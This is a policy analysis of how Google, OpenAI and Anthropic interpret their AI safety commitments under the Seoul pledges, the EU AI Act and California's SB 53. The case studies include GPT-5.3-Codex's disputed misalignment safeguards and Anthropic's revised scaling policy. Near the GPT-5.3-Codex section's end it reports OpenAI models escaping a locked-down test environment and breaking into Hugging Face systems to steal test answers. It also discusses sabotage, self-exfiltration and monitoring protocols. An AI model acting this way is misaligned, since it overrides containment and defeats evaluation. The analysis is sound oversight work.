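Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. It called the model its most capable yet and said it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025). TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reported on 3 April that Google considered the launch an "experimental" release and planned to publish the card later.

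The card appeared about three weeks after the launch and was six pages long, according to Fortune's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*. Google told the magazine that any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reports that Google promised a more detailed technical report once the final version was fully available to the public. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at CDT, called the card "meager" and saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency.

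Google has a reasonable defence in the wording of the commitments. The 2023 promise has no deadline, so a report released with the final version arguably satisfies it. A company might also want to learn from a trial period before it writes its full report. But Google couldn't easily argue that the model was out of scope, since it had marketed the model as ahead of the competition.

The delay also defeated much of the purpose of reporting, because people were using the model while outsiders knew little about its risks. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* gave biological weapons as an example. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build them. Google's model was supposedly better, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it had increased the risk.

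On 29 August 2025, the activist group PauseAI UK released an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, of violating the international pledges. The letter said that the March release "sets a dangerous precedent", according to TIME. The letter also asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, and to publish safety evaluations on a set timeline for all future models, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

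Both requests would fix real gaps in the Seoul commitments, and those gaps make it harder to show that Google broke the commitments. Google could have assessed the risks before the launch, as it had promised, without publishing the results. The delay is better described as gaming in its effect, since it fit the wording but left the public without the information. It is not known whether Google chose the label for that reason. TechCrunch linked the missing reports to Google's faster pace of releases, and haste would also explain them.

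The "experimental" label was still a concern in September 2025, when Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that civil society groups feared Google DeepMind was failing its commitments through a "novel way to release new models". Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI first made Deep Research available without a system card, although it gave Transformer some information about its safety tests, and critics found that Meta's card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's.

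OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a report on GPT-4.1 in 2025. According to Fortune, it said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. It didn't dispute that it was releasing the model.

OpenAI's position fits the 2023 commitments if the frontier moves, and it fits the Seoul commitments if GPT-4.1 was clearly weaker than the best models. If the frontier stays where it was in July 2023, the position is much weaker, because the 2023 commitments would cover GPT-4.1 as long as it was more powerful than the models of that time. OpenAI's reading is natural, but the company decided the question alone. A model can also be risky without being the best, since a somewhat weaker one that is cheap and widely used may give more people access to a dangerous ability than an expensive leading model does.

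### How the laws treat the same conduct

The table shows how the texts, read literally, apply to a model above each law's compute threshold. The California entries are for a large developer, and the EU entries are for a developer that has signed the safety chapter.

| Stage | 2023 commitments | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees use the model | No report | Uncertain; the Commission counts some internal uses as placing on the market | No public report; the framework must cover internal risks |
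| Outside experts test it | No report, since this isn't a public release | Probably no report, since the model is still in development | No report, under the exception for evaluation |
| Selected partners use it for their own work | No report, since this isn't a public release | Report to the AI Office if a partner gets it commercially in the EU | Public report by first access |
| The public uses an "experimental" version | Report if the release is "significant" and ahead of the frontier; no deadline | Report to the AI Office by first access, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Public report by first access |
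| The developer updates a released model | Report only if the update is a "new significant" release | New report before release if the change materially undermines the earlier safety case | Public report if the model is "substantially modified" |

California's law would not allow a three-week delay like Google's for a model it covers. The EU Code might, since it can allow a delay of 15 business days, which is three weeks. But the AI Office would have had an interim report in the meantime.

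SB 53 probably would not have applied to either model, even if it had been in force, because neither is on Epoch AI's list of models above the law's compute threshold. Europe's lower threshold is more likely to cover such models, and a developer that considers its model "not a frontier model" has to argue this to the European Commission. The Commission says that if it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so the developer gains nothing by waiting for the answer. The public might still see no report on a model like GPT-4.1, because the Code's exception for similarly safe models could apply.

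A direct test of whether these laws have changed what developers do would compare the first day outsiders could use each 2026 release from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with the day its system card appeared. SB 53 makes part of this easier because it requires the report to state the model's release date.

A card published on the day of release would be weak evidence that the law had worked. CDT noted in 2025, when no such law was in force, that developers already published most information about new models at release. Better evidence would come from cases in which developers used to publish late or not at all, such as public previews and models they consider behind the frontier. If Google now publishes a card on the first day of an "experimental" release, the law is a plausible reason, but so is the criticism Google received in 2025. Without publication dates for such cases, there is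 no basis for saying that the law has ended late reporting.

### Use inside the company

A developer can avoid the question of what counts as a release by giving only its own company access to a model, which Apollo Research, an AI safety evaluator, calls *internal deployment*. An internal model may need more oversight than one sold to customers. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code.

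Kwon and Casper compared how the AI Act and its Code, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law treat internal use, and found that the California and New York laws cover it most explicitly. Both states require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, and to send regulators regular confidential summaries. But the public report is still required only when a model is deployed to a third party.

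Both laws also require a developer to review its risk assessments before it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A model that writes most of a company's code is surely in extensive use. A six-week trial of a new model by a few dozen researchers is a less clear case, and the developer is the first to judge whether it counts.

The March 2025 version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, had a broader trigger because its definition of "deploy" included the developer's own use of a frontier model, unless that use was reasonably necessary for training, development or evaluation. The later text follows California in requiring access by a third party. New York goes further than California by requiring large developers to register with the state, so the regulator knows which companies to watch but not which models they use internally.

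The EU AI Act covers an AI *system* that a company puts into service "for own use in the Union", but that phrase doesn't mention general-purpose *models*. Kwon and Casper connect the two through one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles. Under this recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On this reading, most internal models in regular use would be covered, since employees usually work with a model through tools and other software. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think that speeding up commercial AI development shouldn't qualify.

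The Commission's guidance is narrower. It counts use in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that answers customers' support requests would probably meet this test, but one that only helps researchers design the next model might not. The words "in the Union" are also hard to apply if all the employees who use the model work in California.

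If internal use counts as placing the model on the market, the developer must give the AI Office a full Model Report. Otherwise, the AI Office mainly sees the developer's general framework and reports of serious incidents. Kwon and Casper expect the second outcome for models that stay internal, even though their reading of the recital seems to support the first.

The clearest gap is in the federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to give the government code, training data and model weights on request. But it would ban only the deployment of models that don't comply, and it defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". A company could ignore the bill's requirements for years while using a model internally, and the government might not know there was anything to request.

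Gradual changes to an internal model can also escape assessment. A company could assess a model in January, then train it a little further every day in February and connect it to more tools. By March it might be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new assessment under the company's own criteria. The EU Code lists access to additional tools as a possible reason to update a report, but here too the developer decides whether the change is material. Products on sale change more slowly because customers want stable versions.

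Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on how a company uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model's work or gives the model access to sensitive infrastructure. This would follow the risk more closely than a release date, though regulators would depend on the company to describe the use truthfully. They also consider starting the duties once an internal model has used a set amount of computing. That would be easier to verify, but it could cover harmless uses that need a lot of computing and miss dangerous ones that need little.

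### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went through most of these stages in 2026. The model has advanced abilities useful for cyberattacks, and Anthropic made it available internally at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues' *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic then gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a cyber-defence programme. On 2 June it announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026).

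The safety argument for releasing such a model this way is strong. If the model can find weaknesses in widely used software, the software's maintainers need time to fix them before attackers get a similar tool. Federal policy also encourages such early access. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework under which developers can show the government a model before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners.

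The same plan could also benefit Anthropic commercially, whether or not it intended that. Its employees can use the model in their work before any competitor has seen it. The company can give large customers priority for limited computing capacity, and competitors have fewer chances to train their own models on the model's outputs.

The legal benefit comes almost entirely from the internal stage. During those six weeks, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish a report on the model. Once partners began to use the model on their own software, the exception for evaluation would no longer fit, because they were mainly looking for weaknesses in that software rather than testing the model. If the model was above California's compute threshold, Anthropic had to publish its report by the first day of that access. Supplying the model commercially to a partner in the EU would also have placed it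 on the European market. Limiting the release to partners therefore did little to postpone the reports, so a wish to avoid them does not explain that part of the plan well.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for wider use, with added safeguards against cyber and biological misuse in Fable 5. This also fits the safety explanation, because a wider release with more safeguards is the expected next step if the limited release was meant to gain time for protective work. But a company that simply wanted to sell a risky model to more customers would do the same, so the sequence doesn't establish Anthropic's motive.

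Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic disputed the basis for the order but disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. The government was reportedly concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. But the order also covered Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had restricted that model to vetted partners.

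Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that a developer write a risk report, with an argument that the model is safe to use, whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. For Mythos Preview, that report would have been due at least six weeks before the public knew the model existed. The developer would still decide what counts as "substantially more capable", but delaying the release would no longer delay the report.

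## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and California's SB 53

California's SB 53 legally binds developers to their safety frameworks, which they write themselves. In February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework.

### How the law enforces a framework the developer wrote

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for the thresholds or safeguards, so a developer can comply by promising little and doing what it promised.

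The developer can also rewrite the framework without anyone's approval, subject only to the 30-day notice. And it is the first to interpret the framework, because it must decide what the wording requires each time it launches a model.

The law penalises both breaches of the framework and misleading statements about compliance, but its good-faith exemption covers only the statements. A developer that honestly misread its own framework could therefore still be penalised for breaching the framework, even if its misleading statements were exempt.

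Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. The law doesn't specify how to count violations when a breach lasts for weeks. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog group can complain but can't sue. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption.

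*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that AI changes quickly and that the companies hold much of the expertise. The law therefore relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government checks their claims. That check is difficult if the developer and its critics can't agree on what the framework requires.

### The release and the High rating

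On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long tasks by itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*).

The rating comes from OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model has High cybersecurity capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. In one test, which requires complete attacks on a simulated network, it succeeded in 80% of scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

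OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex met the definition of High, but rated it High as a precaution because it couldn't rule that out.

OpenAI had prepared the safeguards against customer misuse that a High rating calls for. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and set up a programme to vet security professionals who wanted fuller access. It also delayed full API access, which would have let customers run the model automatically at scale. These steps had a commercial cost, so OpenAI accepted some of the expensive consequences of its framework.

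The dispute was over safeguards against *misalignment*, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Such a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the company's systems.

### The framework and OpenAI's reading of it

A table in the framework lists each capability's risks in one column and the safeguards in another. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column includes protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. *Long-range autonomy* appears only in the risk column. It means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI was concerned that a model with this ability that could also bypass sandboxes and monitoring might undermine the company's control over every other risk.

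OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions.

| Question | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When does OpenAI need misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use? | When a model has High cybersecurity capability | When a model has both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy |
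| What part does autonomy play? | It is part of the risk, and showing that a model lacks it is one way to satisfy the requirement | It is a condition for the requirement to apply at all |
| How does OpenAI establish that a model lacks autonomy? | Through long-range autonomy evaluations | Through proxy tests, because it has no robust evaluations |

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, wrote that the wording "doesn’t look ambiguous to me". The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to the Midas Project's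 own later account (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*).

The framework's structure supports the critics. An appendix lists several ways to show that misalignment safeguards are sufficient, and one is to show that the model lacks autonomous capability. That option would be pointless if a model without long-range autonomy never needed the safeguards. OpenAI also specified in the safeguards column that the internal deployment must be large-scale, and could have added long-range autonomy as a condition there too.

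OpenAI can reply that the framework describes its safeguards as "risk-specific", so if the risk arises only when a model has long-range autonomy, a model without it doesn't need those safeguards. A separate table suggests that OpenAI require a misalignment report when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High rating in any area. This would add little for cybersecurity if a High rating alone were enough to require misalignment safeguards, but it would still matter for biology, where the main table calls for none.

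Independent evidence also suggests that the wording was unclear. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, but that long-range autonomy might turn out to be the crucial condition and the framework didn't settle the matter. He was highly critical of OpenAI and wrote ten months before the dispute, so he had no obvious reason to invent a defence for the company.

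The critics have the better reading, although the framework is ambiguous. OpenAI's failure to clarify it earlier is harder to excuse. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card predicted that models would cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". OpenAI therefore knew it would soon have to apply this part of the framework, and it could have published a clearer version before the law took effect. Instead, it announced its interpretation together with the first model to which it mattered.

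Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. It is also unclear whether the law covers GPT-5.3-Codex, because the system card doesn't state the model's training compute.

### Measuring long-range autonomy

If OpenAI's reading is correct, the case depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Fortune that the model "did not demonstrate" it on proxy evaluations. It said its internal experts agreed, including the Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who oversee the framework. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for this ability and no settled threshold. One of its proxies was TerminalBench, which tests models on command-line tasks.

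The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the ability. It pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The system card has evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks through tens of hours of analysis. But in tests by Irregular, an AI security company, the model solved none of the challenges in a set on planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Working for many hours on a problem chosen by experts is also easier than running an entire attack without direction.

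This evidence gives little basis for ruling out long-range autonomy, though it doesn't establish that the model had it. OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that capability, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of such autonomy. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

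The difference could have an innocent explanation. OpenAI had set cybersecurity thresholds in advance and the model passed them, but the company was still studying how to measure long-range autonomy. A company that assumed every unmeasured ability was present would have to apply its strongest safeguards to every model.

But the choice also spared OpenAI a requirement it was not ready to meet. Its monitoring of internal use checked the model's actions only after they happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document its framework uses to show that safeguards are sufficient. The monitoring did suggest that the model had a low propensity for misalignment, but a rare failure can still do serious harm.

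The misalignment safeguards may have been the binding requirement, in the sense used earlier. They would have restricted OpenAI's own large-scale use of the model more than its sale to the public. But the size of that burden is unknown, and the internal discussion that would show whether it influenced OpenAI's interpretation is not public.

### What has happened since

The Midas Project's claim is an allegation, not a finding. In February, the California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Nolan (2026) returned to the dispute in July in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* and mentioned no enforcement action, though a confidential investigation is still possible.

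OpenAI was slow to publish the clarification it had promised. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision of the company's Preparedness Framework as future work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) also reported that a new version was being prepared. In May, OpenAI had designated a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under California law, so a later breach of the Preparedness Framework might not violate SB 53.

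Later models made the autonomy condition harder to rely on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests.

That same week, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a locked-down test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity. The models reportedly worked without direction for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy" and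 asked where the safeguards were.

That evidence suggests that the condition in OpenAI's own interpretation had been met by July. The incident shows that misalignment safeguards inside the company protect against a real danger. It involved newer models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

The incident led to another dispute over wording. Several experts thought the models had reached Critical, the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed on a plain reading of the definition, but noted that it refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and that the ones used against Hugging Face might not qualify. OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models were Critical and said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers.

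OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, Astra. On 7 August, it determined that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capability and began to require monitoring whenever the model used tools. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes.

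By then, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run remained on hold. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI was therefore willing to accept significant delays and computing demands when the evidence of danger was strong, although it did so after a serious incident. The estimate also gives a rough idea of how much computing power stronger internal safeguards can require, though the monitoring system was more extensive than anything OpenAI had in February.

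### The incentive to promise less

A law that penalises developers for breaking their promises gives them a reason to make vague ones, which are harder to break. Suppose one developer promises to review every action of a High-rated model before it takes effect, and another promises "appropriate oversight". If both only check a sample of actions the next day, the first has clearly violated its framework, but the second can argue that it complied. The developer that made the more precise promise faces more legal risk for the same conduct. Vague wording also makes it easier to defend a statement about compliance as reasonable.

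A larger penalty would not solve this. Restoring the original $10 million maximum would give developers more reason to keep their promises, but also more reason to avoid making precise ones. With a $1 million maximum, both effects are probably small for OpenAI, which Gallagher reports was valued at $730 billion. Bad publicity may matter more, and it can also discourage precise promises.

A precise promise is much easier to check. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI reinterpreted its rule, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, but outsiders could see the conflict at once, which left the company with more to explain.

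Publishing safety documents is useful even when their wording is vague. The Midas Project could make its case against OpenAI because the framework and the system card were public, and OpenAI had to defend its interpretation openly. The 30-day rule also means a developer can't legally make a material change to its promises in secret. But outsiders could judge only OpenAI's reading of its table, not the internal expert opinion that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

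Gallagher argues that audits would not be enough either, because an auditor can only check whether a developer meets the standards that apply to it, and those may be weak. She wants an expert body independent of the companies to write the standards. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, sees SB 53's lack of detailed standards as a possible strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to choose the best ones.

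Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements the law. The state could take a middle course between these positions by requiring developers to name the test that decides each condition in their frameworks and to explain what they will do if no reliable test exists, while leaving the choice of tests to them. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to decide how to treat a model whose autonomy it couldn't measure, and to do so before it had one to launch.

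## Anthropic's scaling policy and the separation of legal from voluntary promises

A developer that can't meet a requirement in its own safety framework may argue about the wording, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex, or change the framework. Anthropic changed its framework in February 2026, dropping an implied promise to stop training and releasing models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptably low. Two months earlier, it had published a separate document to comply with California's SB 53, and OpenAI published one in May 2026. Both companies now keep the promises California can enforce in a different document from their voluntary ones.

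### How the earlier policy worked

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the policy was the first published safety framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

The policy paired capability thresholds with sets of safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). One threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make weapons, including biological ones. A model over that threshold needed the ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's *weights*, the trained numbers that make it work. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to wait. Anthropic's *Responsible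 Scaling Policy* (2025), the May 2025 version, described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

The policy did make Anthropic take demanding steps. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on its version, credits it with much of the company's progress against *jailbreaks*, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Good defences needed work from many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the weapons risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had responded to uncertainty by choosing the more demanding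 option, which is evidence against gaming.

Anthropic also loosened its policy shortly before it had to apply it. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it reached the current one, saying the commitment added needless complexity. On 14 May it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access to the weights, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued publicly that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them one. That argument is sensible, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it activated ASL-3. Karnofsky has since written that some people had understood ASL-3 to cover such insiders, a goal he thought unrealistic in the time available.

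### The pressure on the next thresholds

Crossing the next thresholds would have brought much heavier requirements. People generally understood the old policy to mean that once Anthropic's models reached the highest levels of ability in weapons and AI research, the company would have to protect their weights against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or taking some other step that would slow the company about as much. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach those levels within two years.

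Karnofsky wrote that this put "an enormous amount of pressure" on Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. He added that he didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls.

This is unusually direct testimony about an incentive that outsiders normally have to infer. A company employee has little to gain from admitting to such pressure, although the admission also supported the new policy he was introducing. His assurance about the calls themselves is weaker evidence, because he advised on the policy and the internal discussions aren't public. In the invented example earlier, crossing the threshold delayed a developer by 60 days. Anthropic faced a possible delay of years, so even a careful team would have found it hard to ignore the consequences of a result.

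Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

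With biological weapons, Anthropic had treated a similar doubt as a reason to apply the safeguards. This time it decided the model was below the threshold. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which covers some of what the threshold would have required it to explain, so the decision probably saved it little work.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced AI R&D-4 with a much higher threshold. Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy since February 2025, a year before the Opus 4.6 decision, so the rewrite was not a reaction to that one model, despite the convenient timing. Still, the people who wrote it could see such results coming.

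### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

For models that could help expert teams create new biological or chemical weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It recommends a more demanding standard for the industry, under which every developer should make a strong argument that such teams won't become significantly more dangerous. That would probably take security at about Level 4 on a scale devised by the research institute RAND. Williams and Freund describe that level as protection against theft by states. The old policy required Anthropic to reach it unilaterally.

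Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that paused may lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

To make up for the weaker promise, the new policy requires two kinds of document. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists public goals for improving safeguards, which Anthropic calls "ambitious, yet achievable" and does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic must also publish *Risk Reports* every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In these reports, it must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risks.

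Anthropic intends the Risk Reports to make it easier to be candid. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the high thresholds would have meant pausing or having to build safeguards nobody knew how to build. Now the finding goes into a report, and development can continue. In the invented example, a score of 52 would no longer cost $60 million more than a score of 48, so the testers would have much less reason to hope for 48. But nothing would force the developer to build the missing safeguards.

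Some bad findings still have consequences. If Anthropic concludes that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies carrying on partly by saying that its own models add little to that risk, it must use the report to compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to get governments to act. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the report. These requirements are much less burdensome than a pause, though they may still embarrass the company.

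### A threshold that kept moving

Version 3.0 still has one threshold with serious consequences. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it could dramatically accelerate AI research. If a Risk Report covers such a model and is significantly redacted, an outside reviewer must examine it. The few remaining promises to delay development also depend on the term. Anthropic therefore has a reason to care how it defines the term, and it has revised the definition twice.

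The first definition described a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer either to progress in AI or to the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI. The difference is large because doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the speed of the whole field.

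Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for the models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is for AI progress to double in speed, with automation as a plausible main cause. For example, if more computing power and better methods together normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the speed would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

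The July version also clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools dramatically sped up research but other factors, such as a chip shortage, slowed it by as much. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and in this case the overall pace would be steady. The argument is coherent, but it makes the threshold harder to reach. A company in that position would depend heavily on AI for its research and would have to rely on the policy's separate sabotage threshold to address the danger.

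Other revisions made the policy stricter. Since April, the Trust has been able to ask for an outside review of any Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction, but the same version requires only that at least 200 staff see the full report, rather than everyone with regular clearance. The changes don't all favour the company, which suggests that Anthropic isn't revising the policy only for its own convenience.

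### Whether a cheaper promise still has force

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later changed their minds. They worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Faced with such a model under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to either break its promise, which would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps a regulator's attention, or pause, a sacrifice large enough to convince others of the danger. They don't expect the same effect from a report that finds high risk but defends releasing the model anyway. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

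They came to see the policy more favourably mainly because the Roadmap and Risk Reports make Anthropic more transparent, including about its internal models, which helps make up for the lost promise. They were also less worried than others about that loss because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or later used an exception, and the possibility of using an exception would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its models added. They thought it better to drop the promise openly and explain why, and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard.

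Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, agreed in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that admitting the change early was better than breaking the promise later. But he argued that the old promise had been enforceable only because people would be angry if Anthropic broke it, and he did not expect a list of goals to make the company as afraid of looking bad. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, welcomed the reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

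Oliver Habryka, a critic quoted by Mowshowitz, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, conceded that much of the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgement. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but people who took a job there or defended the company because of the promise got less than they had reason to expect, and they have reason to trust its next promise less.

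Karnofsky argues that the policy's force came mainly from the leaders' public commitment to a goal, not from the threat of a pause. Everyone in the company knew about the commitment, so anyone who endangered the goal met resistance. A missed Roadmap goal would still embarrass the company and count against people in performance reviews. He compares this to running, where someone trying for a personal best will run faster than someone trying for a world record.

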